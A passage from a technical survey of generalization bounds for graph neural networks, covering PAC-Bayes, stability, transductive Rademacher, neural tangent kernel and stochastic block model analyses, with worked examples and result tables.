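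$$R(f)\le\hat R_\gamma(f)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B_x^2L^2K\,\tfrac1n\|S^{L-1}\mathbf{1}\|^2\,\Phi(w)+\ln(LN/\delta)}{\gamma^2N}}\right).$$

With two classes, width 128 and four layers, $h\ln(Lh)$ is about 800 and $K$ is 2, so the leading term shrinks by a factor of about 20.

The graph enters the bound through the factor $\tfrac1n\|S^{L-1}\mathbf{1}\|^2$. This is the average squared node value after every node starts at 1 and the values are spread along the edges $L-1$ times. For a GCN on formaldehyde, one step gives 1.311 for carbon and 0.854 for each of the other atoms, so the factor is 0.976. A GCN's factor equals 1 on regular graphs and never exceeds 1. It stays above 0.97 for formaldehyde at any depth, and above 0.75 for a star with 100 leaves. The graph's structure therefore has little influence on this bound when the diffusion matrix is a GCN's.

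The factor matters more for networks that average over a node and its neighbours. If every node has the value 1, averaging leaves all the values unchanged, so the new factor is exactly 1. The averaging matrix is not symmetric, and its spectral norm can be large. For the star with 100 leaves, the norm is at least 5, so with three diffusion layers a bound based on the spectral norm contains a factor of at least 125.

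Yi's second theorem describes the graph by the eigenvalues of $S$. The width returns, but without its logarithm, and layer $\ell$ contributes the factor

$$g_\ell=\max_i|\lambda_i^{L-\ell-1}|\cdot\max_j|\psi(\lambda_j)\lambda_j^{\ell-1}|.$$

The analyst chooses the filter function $\psi$, for example one that emphasizes signals that vary little between neighbours. With the filters Yi considers, the factor grows no faster than the largest eigenvalue to the power $L-1$, as in earlier bounds.

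Yi compares the theorems with the bounds of Liao and colleagues and of Sun and Lin, and concludes that the first theorem is tighter by at least a factor of $\ln(Lh)$ under the root. In the remarks after the theorems, Yi does not compare them with Ju's bound, which concerns the average loss and smooth activations. The proof also has two weak points. First, it bounds the change in the output by its first-order approximation and drops the remainder, although the noise is not infinitely small. Second, the margin lemma requires a single draw of noise to change the output only slightly on all graphs at once, but the sensitivity matrix that produces the factor $K$ contains the features of a single graph. With a sensitivity matrix that does not depend on the features, Yi obtains $h^2$ instead of $K$, which is larger than the older $h\ln(Lh)$. The improvement from width to number of classes is therefore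 less secure than it appears from the formula.

Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, extended the method to MPNNs under the attacks that Sun and Lin considered. They too replaced the hidden width with the number of classes, using the same argument about the rank of the sensitivity matrix.

### Noise stability of trained networks

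No complete bound in this line of work has been shown to be non-vacuous on a real dataset. Liao and colleagues measured tightness by computing their bound for trained networks, and Yi compares formulas. Ju and colleagues computed bounds for GCNs and MPNNs with two, four and six layers on COLLAB and the two IMDB datasets, and their own bound was smaller than both earlier bounds in every case. They report the values only in plots. The comparison is not entirely like for like, because the networks used ReLU, which Ju's theorem excludes. Ju's formula for Liao's bound also uses $\|X\|$ instead of the norm of the longest feature vector, which hides how much $\|X\|$ enlarges Ju's own bound.

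Ju and colleagues come closest to the observed gaps when they use the trace of the Hessian itself, before replacing it with norms through the chain rule. In their plots, this measure has the same scale as the true gap, and both grow sublinearly with depth. They call the measure non-vacuous, but their theorem uses the largest trace over the unknown distribution, which cannot be computed from a finite sample, and includes a remainder with an unspecified constant. The measure therefore estimates the gap accurately in these experiments but does not provide a guaranteed bound on it.

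It also suggests a way to train. Ju and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained five-layer GINs to predict properties of molecules. At each step they added random noise to one copy of the weights, subtracted the same noise from another, and followed the average gradient over ten such pairs. This penalizes the trace of the Hessian. The table gives the area under the ROC curve in percent, which is the probability that the network ranks a random positive molecule above a random negative one.

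| Dataset | Molecules | Early stopping | Best other method | Noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDER | 1,427 | 61.1 | 64.4 | 65.1 |
| ClinTox | 1,478 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| BACE | 1,513 | 82.9 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| BBBP | 2,039 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Tox21 | 7,831 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

The method performed best on all five datasets, although its lead on BACE was within the variation between random seeds. On BACE, it reduced the trace of the Hessian more than early stopping did, and it narrowed the gap between training and test loss most clearly with only 600 training molecules.

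## Predicting nodes within one graph, 2019–2026

The bounds so far assume independent training graphs. In node-level tasks, the examples are usually nodes of a single graph and are not independent. If one document in Cora cites another, each document's features are used to predict the other's label, and the two are also more likely to share a topic. Such dependence reduces the information in a sample. With 140 independent labels, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap of a fixed function to 0.10 at 95 percent confidence. If the 140 documents formed seven groups of 20 near-copies, the sample would be equivalent to only seven independent labels, and the limit would be 0.46.

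It is also unclear what "expected error" means here. Vasileiou and colleagues point out that some papers draw a graph and a node together at random, while others fix the graph and draw only the node. Theorists have mainly dealt with the dependence between nodes either by treating each node with its neighbourhood as an independent example, or by holding the whole graph fixed and treating only the choice of labelled nodes as random.

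### Replacing one training node

*Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Verma and Zhang, 2019) analyses a single GCN layer and treats neighbourhoods as independent. Each example consists of a node, its direct neighbours and its label. Independence holds exactly if one draws the nodes at random, with replacement, from a fixed graph, but the guarantee then covers only the nodes of that graph.

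Their argument uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network changes when one training example changes. Suppose that replacing any one of the $m$ training nodes changes the loss at every node by at most $2\beta$, on average over the random order of training. A training node and a new node come from the same distribution, so exchanging them shows that the average gap is at most $2\beta$. For a loss between 0 and $M$, a concentration inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

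$$R-\hat R\le 2\beta+(4m\beta+M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Unlike uniform convergence, this argument considers only the functions that training produces.

To find $\beta$, Verma and Zhang compare two runs of stochastic gradient descent that start from the same weights and visit the nodes in the same order. The training sets differ in one node. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between the two sets of weights after $t$ steps, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the largest absolute eigenvalue of the diffusion matrix, which they call the graph filter. For feature vectors of length 1, diffusion produces values of at most $\lambda$. Set the Lipschitz and smoothness constants of the loss and activation to 1. With probability $1-1/m$, a step uses a node that both training sets contain, and the two gradients differ by at most $\lambda^2\Delta_t$. With probability $1/m$, it uses the replaced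 node, and they differ by at most $2\lambda$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{t+1}]\le(1+\eta\lambda^2)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t]+\frac{2\eta\lambda}{m}.$$

Adding up $T$ steps, and multiplying by $\lambda$ to turn a change in weights into a change in loss, gives

$$\beta\le\frac{(1+\eta\lambda^2)^T-1}{m}.$$

Verma and Zhang summarize this as $O(\lambda^{2T})/m$, where $T$ is the number of training steps, not layers. The proof needs a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes that the gradient of the loss changes no faster than the gradient of the output, which ordinary losses violate. The usual smoothness assumption would add a second term in $\lambda^2$ and change only the constants.

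The largest eigenvalue of an unnormalized filter can grow with the graph. If one node has 100 neighbours, the adjacency matrix with self-links has an eigenvalue of at least 11, while a GCN's normalized matrix has $\lambda=1$. The table gives the resulting bounds for 140 labelled nodes, 100 passes through the data (14,000 steps), $M=1$ and 95 percent confidence.

| Learning rate | Normalized, λ = 1 | Unnormalized, λ = 11 |
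|---|---|---|
| 1/14,000 | 0.84 | about 10⁵² |
| 1 | about 10⁴²¹⁴ | about 10²⁹²⁰⁹ |

Normalization makes the bound independent of graph size, but the bound is still uninformative at ordinary learning rates. At the learning rate of 1/14,000, the normalized network's weights can move a distance of at most 1 over all of training.

Verma and Zhang ran experiments on the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed with a learning rate of 1. Unnormalized filters had much larger gaps between training and test loss than normalized ones. They also compared the weights of networks trained with and without a change to a single training node. The weights drifted far apart with unnormalized filters but soon settled at a fixed distance with normalized ones. The gaps in loss also levelled off during training, although the bound keeps growing with every step, which Verma and Zhang take as a sign that their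 bound is pessimistic.

### A fixed graph with randomly chosen labels

The transductive approach needs no assumption about how nodes depend on each other, because it treats the graph, the features and the labels of all $n$ nodes as fixed. The only randomness is in which $m$ nodes have their labels revealed, and these are drawn uniformly without replacement. The generalization gap is the average loss on the other $n-m$ nodes minus the average loss on the $m$ labelled ones. Cora's standard split differs slightly from this model, because it takes exactly 20 documents from each class.

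Esser, Vankadara and Ghoshdastidar (2021), in *Learning Theory Can (Sometimes) Explain Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, first showed that the VC dimension is of little use here. Ignoring biases, the last layer of a GCN multiplies the diffusion matrix $S$ by some other matrix. The $n$ outputs therefore always form a vector in the column space of $S$, whose dimension is the rank $r$ of $S$. Each node corresponds to a fixed vector $z_i$ with $r$ entries, and its output is $a\cdot z_i$ for some $a$ that depends on the weights. Linear classifiers of this form shatter at most $r$ points, so the VC dimension is at most $r$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap between the error on all nodes and the training error is at most

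$$\sqrt{\frac8m\Big(r\ln(em)+\ln\frac4\delta\Big)}.$$

Edges can reduce the rank. In a complete graph with self-links, all rows of $S$ are equal, so $r=1$ and every node gets the same output. But the rank of most connected graphs is close to $n$, and a VC dimension of $n$ places no restriction on how $n$ nodes can be labeled. The bound exceeds 1 whenever $r\ge m$. For example, a rank of 2,000 and 140 labels would give a bound of 26.

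Esser and colleagues also list the width of the last hidden layer as a limit on the VC dimension. Their proof doesn't establish this limit because it keeps the hidden weights fixed. On a graph without edges, a ReLU network with a single hidden unit can separate nodes by any hyperplane, so it can shatter $d+1$ nodes with $d$ features each. Even if the VC dimension were at most 16, the bound for 140 labels would be 2.4.

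They obtained more from the transductive Rademacher complexity, which Ran El-Yaniv and Dmitry Pechyony had introduced. Give each of the $n$ nodes a random sign $\sigma_i$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with probability $p$ each, and 0 otherwise. The complexity of a class $\mathcal{F}$ is

$$\mathfrak{R}_{m,n}(\mathcal{F})=\Big(\frac1m+\frac1{n-m}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(i)\Big].$$

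With the standard choice $p=m(n-m)/n^2$, a single function scores 0. A class that can produce every labelling with $\pm1$ scores 2, the largest possible difference between two averages of such numbers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

$$\mathfrak{R}_{m,n}(\mathcal{F})+5.05\,\frac{n\sqrt{\min(m,n-m)}}{m(n-m)}+0.8\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\delta)}{m(n-m)}}.$$

The last two terms do not depend on the network. For Cora with 140 labels they add up to 0.57 at 95 percent confidence, and with 28 labels they exceed 1.

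For a GCN with $L$ layers and feature matrix $X$, Esser and colleagues bound the complexity by

$$\frac{n}{m(n-m)}\Big[c_1n\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\big(c_2\|S\|_\infty\big)^k+c_3\big(c_2\|S\|_\infty\big)^L\,\|SX\|_{2\to\infty}\sqrt{\ln n}\Big].$$

Here $\|S\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute row sum of $S$, and $\|SX\|_{2\to\infty}$ is the length of the longest column of $SX$. The constant $c_1$ is proportional to the permitted size of the biases, and $c_2$ to that of the weights. The theorem in the main text omits the factor $n/(m(n-m))$ from the term with $SX$, but the proof in the appendix includes it.

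The bias term is a weak point because $n^2/(m(n-m))$ is never below 4, so it does not vanish however many labels there are. Without biases, the bound depends on normalization and on $SX$. For a two-layer network on a star graph with 100 leaves, $\|S\|_\infty^2$ is 10,201 for the adjacency matrix with self-links and about 50 for the normalized matrix.

The matrix $SX$ contains the features after one round of diffusion. In a graph of 100 documents split into two groups of 50, with each document linked to every other in its group, the normalized $S$ averages features within each group. A feature that is $+1$ in one group and $-1$ in the other stays unchanged, and its column has Euclidean norm 10. If a feature is $+1$ for half of each group and $-1$ for the other half, the averages are 0 and its column becomes zero. The bound is therefore larger when the features match the graph's groups, even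 though this is also when the network can learn the groups.

Esser and colleagues checked this on random graphs with two communities, with 500 nodes and 100 labels by default. The measured gap did grow with the agreement between features and communities, and they suggest that disagreement may help prevent overfitting. The gap stayed roughly constant as the graph grew, but fell sharply with the first additional labels and then levelled off. On Cora, where the true agreement is unknown, they added noise to the features and saw a similar pattern. They plotted only the shape of the bound, because its values lie outside the range of the measured errors. The experiments therefore support the direction of the predicted trends, but not the size of the bound.

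### Depth and oversmoothing

Oversmoothing, the loss of differences between nodes in a deep network, is easiest to see in a GCN without nonlinearities, as Ayday and colleagues explain. The output is $S^LX$ times a product of weight matrices, and $S^L$ approaches a rank-one matrix as the depth $L$ grows. In formaldehyde, the features of oxygen and hydrogen differ by (1, −1) at the start and by (0.5, −0.5) after one round of diffusion. Each further round halves the difference, so after ten rounds it is below a thousandth. In the limit, only node degrees distinguish the atoms.

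Oversmoothing does not in itself widen the generalization gap. A network that gives all nodes nearly the same output has high error on labelled and unlabelled nodes alike, so its gap is small. A bound that grows with depth describes overfitting, not oversmoothing. Ayday and colleagues add that such bounds cannot explain why many GNNs become less accurate with depth.

The bound of Esser and colleagues grows exponentially with depth unless the weights shrink to compensate. In their experiments, the gap rose clearly up to three layers and then more slowly. They also studied residual connections, which mix a share $\alpha$ of the original features into every layer. A larger $\alpha$ lowers the bound if the permitted biases are as large as the largest row sum of the features. The measured gaps on Cora and the random graphs followed the predicted order, possibly because a deep network with a large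 $\alpha$ behaves much like a shallow one.

Oono and Suzuki (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization Analysis of Transduction through Gradient Boosting*, proved a bound on the test error itself that can fall with depth. It applies to multi-scale networks, whose prediction adds up contributions from several depths. Their method trains the network one depth at a time. At step $t$ it diffuses the features once more, trains a small network on the result, and adds that network's output to the prediction. The weak learning condition requires this output to have a positive inner product with the negative gradient of the training loss, so that it points roughly in a direction that reduces the loss. If the condition holds equally well at every step, the training error after $T$ steps is $O(1/T)$.

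The complexity term for a training set of $m$ nodes is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m(n-m)}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{D_t\,\|P_tX\|_F}{\alpha_t},$$

where $P_t$ is the product of the diffusion matrices up to step $t$, $D_t$ depends on the weight limits and $\alpha_t$ comes from the weak learning condition. If the terms shrink geometrically, their sum stays bounded as $T$ grows, while the training error keeps falling.

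But smoothing affects both parts of the bound. It shrinks $P_tX$, which lowers complexity, and it also removes the differences between nodes that the next small network needs to satisfy the condition. Choosing a class of small networks that can satisfy the condition for every possible gradient does not solve this, because Oono and Suzuki proved that any such class has a complexity above a fixed constant, however many labels there are.

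On CiteSeer, training and test loss fell until the model had about 40 components, and the condition held while they fell. Both losses then levelled off, and the angle between the new output and the negative gradient fluctuated. A version that also chose how to combine powers of the adjacency matrix reached 80.9 percent accuracy on Cora, 73.1 on CiteSeer and 79.1 on PubMed, compared with 81.5, 70.3 and 79.0 for the GCN.

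In *On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021), Weilin Cong, Morteza Ramezani and Mehrdad Mahdavi questioned whether oversmoothing is the main problem with deep GCNs. They found that deep GCNs can reach high training accuracy if trained properly, which would be impossible if their nodes had become indistinguishable. The same networks did poorly on test nodes, so in these cases the loss of accuracy came from the generalization gap. The paper's remedy separates the weight matrices from the diffusion steps.

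Tang and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Generalization of Graph Neural Networks*, included the training process in the transductive analysis. They applied a version of transductive Rademacher complexity to the gradients of the loss, which bounds the difference between the gradients on labelled and unlabelled nodes. According to Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, the resulting bounds show how step size, number of steps and the network's Lipschitz constants interact with the split into training and test nodes.

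### More edges and new nodes

Wang and colleagues argue that edges can cause overfitting. Aggregation makes the vectors of neighbouring nodes more similar. They measure this similarity by the Dirichlet energy, which sums the squared differences between the vectors at the two ends of each edge, scaled by degree. Smoother vectors make the training labels easier to fit, but the network may then rely on patterns that the test graph lacks. In May 2026 they published a Rademacher bound that grows with the number of edges that effectively take part in aggregation and also includes the usual terms for the weights. They also propose penalizing these edges during training, and report that this improved generalization on benchmark datasets.

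The number of edges alone cannot determine the generalization gap. A complete graph has every possible edge, but a GCN on it gives all nodes the same output and so has almost no capacity to overfit. Their explanation is more plausible when the training and test graphs differ, because the harm comes from structure in the training graph that does not recur in the test graph.

Transductive bounds do not cover nodes that join the graph after training, such as new users of a social network. Tang and Liu (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification*, treat the features, label and edges of the next node as random, with a distribution that depends on the existing graph. The expected error is the average loss on that node. Existing nodes may depend on each other and follow different distributions, so the PAC-Bayes bounds contain terms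 for dependence and for change over time. The paper makes these terms explicit when the nodes come from a Markov process in which the influence of the starting point decays exponentially. It also gives conditions under which the generalization gap of a one-layer GCN tends to zero as the graph grows, with stronger assumptions about the edges for two layers.

One of the general assumptions is that the Frobenius norm of the normalized adjacency matrix is bounded. On a regular graph with $n$ nodes of degree $d$ and self-links, this norm is $\sqrt{n/(d+1)}$, so it stays bounded as $n$ grows only if $d$ grows in proportion to $n$. That is unrealistic for citation networks, where most documents have a few links however large the collection.

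### Labels from many graphs, and predicting links

Some node-level datasets contain many graphs. Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction*, assume that nodes from different graphs are independent, while nodes in the same graph may depend on each other in any way. Let $N$ be the number of labelled nodes and $q$ the largest number that come from one graph. One can then divide the sample into $q$ groups, each with at most one node per graph, so that the nodes within a group are independent. For a loss of at most $M$, the gap is at most

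$$2C\varepsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2q\big((2K_\varepsilon+1)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}{N}}$$

for every $\varepsilon>0$. Here $K_\varepsilon$ is the covering number of the set of all possible nodes at radius $\varepsilon$, with a distance that compares their computation trees, and $C$ depends on the network and the loss. The effective sample size is thus $N/q$. If all labels come from one graph, $q=N$ and the bound never shrinks.

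For a single fixed graph, Vasileiou and colleagues prove a transductive bound that also requires stability: exchanging one training node for one test node must change the predictions only slightly. Its main term is

$$M K_\varepsilon\Big(\frac1{\sqrt m}+\frac1{\sqrt{n-m}}\Big)\sqrt{2(2K_\varepsilon+1)\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

For Cora with 140 labels and $M=1$, this term exceeds 1 if covering the documents takes three or more balls. A larger $\varepsilon$ reduces the number of balls needed but increases the other term, $2C\varepsilon$.

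Both results extend to link prediction, where the network estimates whether two nodes share an edge. Older methods compute a vector for each node separately and then combine the two vectors. In a six-node cycle all nodes have the same vector, so such a method gives a pair of neighbours the same score as a pair of opposite nodes. Newer methods first change the graph, for example by marking the two nodes being scored, and then pass messages. The framework covers these methods by measuring distances between computation trees in the changed graph. According to Vasileiou and colleagues, nobody had analysed the generalization of these newer methods before.

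They tested the role of $q$ on two synthetic datasets, PATTERN and CLUSTER. On each dataset, they trained on 120,000 nodes from either about 1,000 graphs or about ten times as many.

| Dataset | Training graphs | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN | 1,003 | 0.174 | 0.796 | 0.622 |
| PATTERN | 11,200 | 0.258 | 0.358 | 0.100 |
| CLUSTER | 1,017 | 0.249 | 1.801 | 1.552 |
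| CLUSTER | 9,600 | 1.574 | 1.511 | 0.063 |

Spreading the labels over more graphs reduced the gap by a factor of 6 on PATTERN and 25 on CLUSTER. If $q$ fell in proportion to the average number of labelled nodes per graph, the square-root term would shrink only by a factor of about 3. The PATTERN result is the better evidence, because the test loss more than halved. CLUSTER has six classes, so random guessing gives a loss of about 1.79. The network trained on 9,600 graphs did little better than that even on its training nodes, so its gap is small mostly because it learned little.

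## Error rates for simplified networks and random graphs, 2019–2026

Theorists can calculate the error of the network that training finds instead of bounding the error of every function in a class. Ayday and colleagues argue that this calculation is necessary to explain why accuracy falls with depth and why some GNNs do well on homophilic graphs, where edges mostly join nodes of the same class, but badly on heterophilic graphs, where edges mostly join nodes of different classes. The calculation is too hard for an ordinary network on arbitrary data, so theorists have made the network infinitely wide, removed its nonlinearities, or assumed that the graph and its features come from a known random model.

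### Training as regression with a fixed kernel

Suppose gradient descent trains a network with weights $\theta$ on the squared loss of $N$ graphs, in very small steps. The vector $u$ of outputs on the training graphs then changes according to

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-H(t)\,(u-y),\qquad H_{ij}=\Big\langle\frac{\partial f_\theta(G_i)}{\partial\theta},\frac{\partial f_\theta(G_j)}{\partial\theta}\Big\rangle.$$

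The entry $H_{ij}$ measures how strongly a step that corrects the output on $G_j$ also moves the output on $G_i$. In general $H$ changes as the weights change. In a very wide network, however, each weight has to move only slightly, so $H$ stays almost constant, and the randomness of the initial weights averages out. The matrix approaches a fixed one, $\Theta$, whose entries $\Theta(G_i,G_j)$ are values of the neural tangent kernel. If the outputs start near zero, the trained network then gives the same predictions as kernel regression:

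$$f(G)=\sum_{i,j}\Theta(G,G_i)\,(\Theta^{-1})_{ij}\,y_j.$$

Du, Hou and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out this kernel for GNNs. Their method goes through the layers and keeps one number for every pair of nodes from the two graphs. Aggregation adds up these numbers over all pairs of neighbours, each ReLU layer applies a known formula, and the readout adds up all pairs of nodes. Their theorems cover a network with one message-passing layer, in which a node adds its own features to those of its neighbours and rescales the sum to length 1. If $\bar h_u$ is the result, the kernel is, up to a constant factor,

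$$\Theta(G,G')=\sum_{u\in G}\sum_{v\in G'}\kappa(\bar h_u\cdot\bar h_v),\qquad \kappa(s)=\frac{2s(\pi-\arccos s)+\sqrt{1-s^2}}{2\pi}.$$

Two nodes contribute 1 if their vectors agree, about 0.16 if the vectors are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite.

For independent training graphs and a loss between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant 1, the expected loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

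$$R(f)=O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{y^\top\Theta^{-1}y\cdot\mathrm{tr}(\Theta)}}{N}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right).$$

There is no training error in the formula because kernel regression fits every label exactly. Unlike the VC bound, this one depends on the labels. For coin-toss labels, the product under the first root averages at least $N^2$, so the bound is uninformative, as it should be. It is small when the labels follow a pattern that suits the kernel. Du and colleagues prove this for labels of the form

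$$y=\alpha_1\sum_{u}\bar h_u\cdot\beta_1+\sum_{l\ge1}\alpha_{2l}\sum_u(\bar h_u\cdot\beta_{2l})^{2l},$$

for which

$$\sqrt{y^\top\Theta^{-1}y}\le2|\alpha_1|\,\|\beta_1\|+\sum_{l\ge1}\sqrt{2\pi}\,(2l-1)\,|\alpha_{2l}|\,\|\beta_{2l}\|^{2l}.$$

The trace is at most of order $Nn^2$ for graphs with up to $n$ nodes. For example, if every graph has $n$ nodes and the label is the average of $\bar h_u\cdot\beta$ over the nodes, with $\|\beta\|=1$, then the first root is at most $2/n$, the factor $n$ cancels, and the leading term is about $2/\sqrt N$. For the 134,000 molecules of QM9, this is 0.005, up to a constant factor.

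Such a small value is possible because the assumptions are strong. The labels must follow the formula without noise, and the formula contains no cubes or higher odd powers. Rescaling also discards information. In formaldehyde, the sums for carbon and hydrogen are (2, 2) and (1, 1), which point in the same direction, so the network cannot distinguish the two atoms. $\Theta$ must also be invertible. If colour refinement cannot distinguish two training graphs, $\Theta$ has two identical rows and the theorem does not apply.

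Du and colleagues tested kernels of deeper networks on seven benchmarks and got the highest accuracy on four. The kernel reached 83.6 percent on COLLAB, against 81.0 for the best other method, and 67.9 percent on PTC, against 64.6. The PTC lead is uncertain because results varied by about seven points between test folds. On the NCI1 molecules, accuracy tended to rise with depth between 8 and 16 layers. Computing and fitting the kernel took two minutes on IMDB-BINARY, compared with 19 for a GIN. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of graphs, though, and QM9 has about nine billion pairs of graphs.

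### Depth, normalization and skip connections

Kernels for single nodes show how the diffusion matrix $S$ affects a wide GCN. Ayday and colleagues describe two of them. The Gaussian process kernel belongs to a network whose hidden weights stay at their random initial values, so that training changes only the last layer. At initialization the outputs of such a network on all nodes follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and the kernel is its covariance. The calculation starts from $\Sigma_0=SXX^\top S^\top$ and repeats

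$$E_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma_\ell)}\big[\sigma(z)\sigma(z)^\top\big],\qquad \Sigma_{\ell+1}=S\,E_\ell\,S^\top.$$

The tangent kernel adds contributions from training the hidden layers. On Cora, both kernels of a two-layer GCN have visible blocks that correspond to the seven document classes, and the blocks are clearer in the tangent kernel.

Without the activation, the kernel after $L$ rounds of diffusion is $S^LXX^\top(S^L)^\top$, so oversmoothing affects it directly. On a connected graph with the usual symmetric normalization, the entry for nodes $u$ and $v$ becomes proportional to $\sqrt{(\deg(u)+1)(\deg(v)+1)}$ as $L$ grows, so degrees distort the comparison of nodes. Row normalization, which averages equally over a node and its neighbours, avoids this distortion, although all entries still eventually become equal. Skip (residual) connections keep the differences between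 the original features in the kernel. Ayday and colleagues report that tangent kernel analysis explains why row normalization and skip connections make GCNs more accurate. They also report that the Gaussian process limit shows how graph attention networks, which learn how much weight each neighbour gets, can avoid oversmoothing. For these networks, the limit requires infinitely many parallel attention mechanisms as well as infinite width.

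### Averaging over neighbours in a random graph

The kernel results simplify the network but make no assumption about how the graph relates to the labels, whereas the contextual stochastic block model specifies that relationship. It assigns each of $n$ nodes to one of two classes by a coin toss. Two nodes share an edge with probability $p$ if they belong to the same class and $q$ otherwise, so $p>q$ gives a homophilic graph and $p<q$ a heterophilic one. Each node also has a $d$-dimensional feature vector equal to its class mean, $a$ or $b$, plus independent Gaussian noise.

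Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, asked when averaging over neighbours helps a linear classifier. Let the noise in each feature have standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, and let $k\approx n(p+q)/2$ be the average number of neighbours. The average around a node of the first class is then approximately

$$\frac{p\,a+q\,b}{p+q}+\text{noise of standard deviation }\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}}.$$

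For the other class, $a$ and $b$ swap places. Averaging thus shrinks the distance between the class means by the factor $|p-q|/(p+q)$, but it shrinks the noise by $\sqrt k$. The ratio of distance to noise changes by the absolute value of

$$\lambda=\sqrt k\;\frac{p-q}{p+q}.$$

One experiment used 400 nodes, 60 features, $p=0.5$ and $q=0.1$, so a node has about 120 neighbours and $\lambda\approx7.3$. If the class means are two standard deviations apart, the best linear classifier on the features alone misclassifies 16 percent of the nodes. After averaging, the means are more than 14 standard deviations apart, and the error falls below one in a million. If a node has only four neighbours and three of them share its class, $\lambda=1$ and averaging alone does not reduce the error.

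Baranwal and colleagues derived thresholds from this calculation. If the means are at most of order $1/\sqrt d$ apart, the probability that any linear classifier separates the two classes by their features is exponentially small in $d$. After averaging, a distance larger than $1/\sqrt{dk}$ by a logarithmic factor is enough. Below $1/\sqrt{dk}$, no single classifier separates the classes in every one of a large collection of such graphs.

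The result also covers training. Logistic regression on the averaged features, with weights of length at most $R$, reaches a loss of at most about

$$\exp\Big(-\frac R2\,\|a-b\|\,\frac{p-q}{p+q}\Big).$$

The same rate holds on a new graph with different edge probabilities $p'>q'$ if the class means are unchanged, because the best direction for separating the classes, $b-a$, does not depend on the edge probabilities. If the new graph were heterophilic, the averaged means would swap sides and the classifier would misclassify most nodes.

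These theorems require dense and clearly homophilic graphs. The average degree must grow faster than $\ln^2n$, the number of nodes must grow faster than $d\ln d$, and $(p-q)/(p+q)$ must stay above a positive constant. Cora, by contrast, averages four links per document, while $\ln^2n$ is about 62, and has 2,708 nodes, while $d\ln d$ is about 10,400. In simulations with edge probabilities below $\ln^2n/n$, averaging was no better than ordinary logistic regression.

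Baranwal and colleagues nevertheless found a benefit on real data. In Cora, PubMed and a network of Wikipedia pages, they picked two classes and separated each from the rest. Averaging lowered the test error in five of the six cases. In the sixth, the features alone gave an error of only about 8 percent, and averaging raised it. The advantage shrank as they added random edges between classes to the test graph, and could turn into a disadvantage.

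### Double descent

If the degree grows while $(p-q)/(p+q)$ stays fixed, $\lambda$ tends to infinity, so the task becomes easy in large graphs. In *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks*, Shi, Pan and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case in which $\lambda$ stays fixed. The number of features $d$ grows in proportion to the number of nodes $n$, with ratio $\alpha=n/d$. The class means are $2\sqrt{\mu/\alpha}$ noise standard deviations apart, where $\mu$ sets the strength of the features. The network, $AXw$, applies one round of diffusion and then trainable weights $w$, with no activation. It is trained by least-squares regression on the $\pm1$ labels of $m$ nodes.

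For $m>d$ and no regularization, the training and test losses in the limit of large graphs are

$$R_{\text{train}}=R_0\,\frac{m-d}{m},\qquad R_{\text{test}}=R_0\,\frac{m}{m-d},\qquad R_0=\frac{\alpha+\mu}{\alpha+\mu+\lambda^2(1+\mu)}.$$

These are values, not bounds. For $\mu=1$ and $\alpha=5$ they give:

| Labels per feature, $m/d$ | Share of nodes labelled | Train / test loss, $\lambda=1$ | Train / test loss, $\lambda=3$ |
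|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 22% | 0.07 / 8.25 | 0.02 / 2.75 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.38 / 1.50 | 0.13 / 0.50 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.56 / 1.00 | 0.19 / 0.33 |

Predicting zero for every node gives a loss of 1, and with the weaker graph the network needs 80 percent of the labels just to match that. With many labels, the gap between the two losses approaches $2R_0\,d/m$, so it shrinks as $1/m$, whereas bounds based on the VC dimension shrink only as $1/\sqrt m$, up to a logarithmic factor.

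The test loss rises sharply as the number of labels $m$ falls towards the number of features $d$. When $m=d$, exactly one choice of weights fits all the labels, and it usually includes very large weights. With fewer labels, many choices fit, and regression can select one with small weights. As the number of labels increases, the test loss therefore rises to a peak at $m=d$ and then falls. This pattern is called double descent because the error can fall on both sides of the peak. Near the peak, accuracy drops to 50 percent, and for a range of $m$ below $d$, additional labels make predictions worse.

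Homophily changes the shape of the test loss curve. In a noisy graph, with $\lambda$ near zero, the loss rises from the first labels onward. In an informative graph, it falls, rises to the peak, then falls again. Strong regularization removes the peak. There is also no peak if there are more features than nodes, because the number of labels never reaches $d$.

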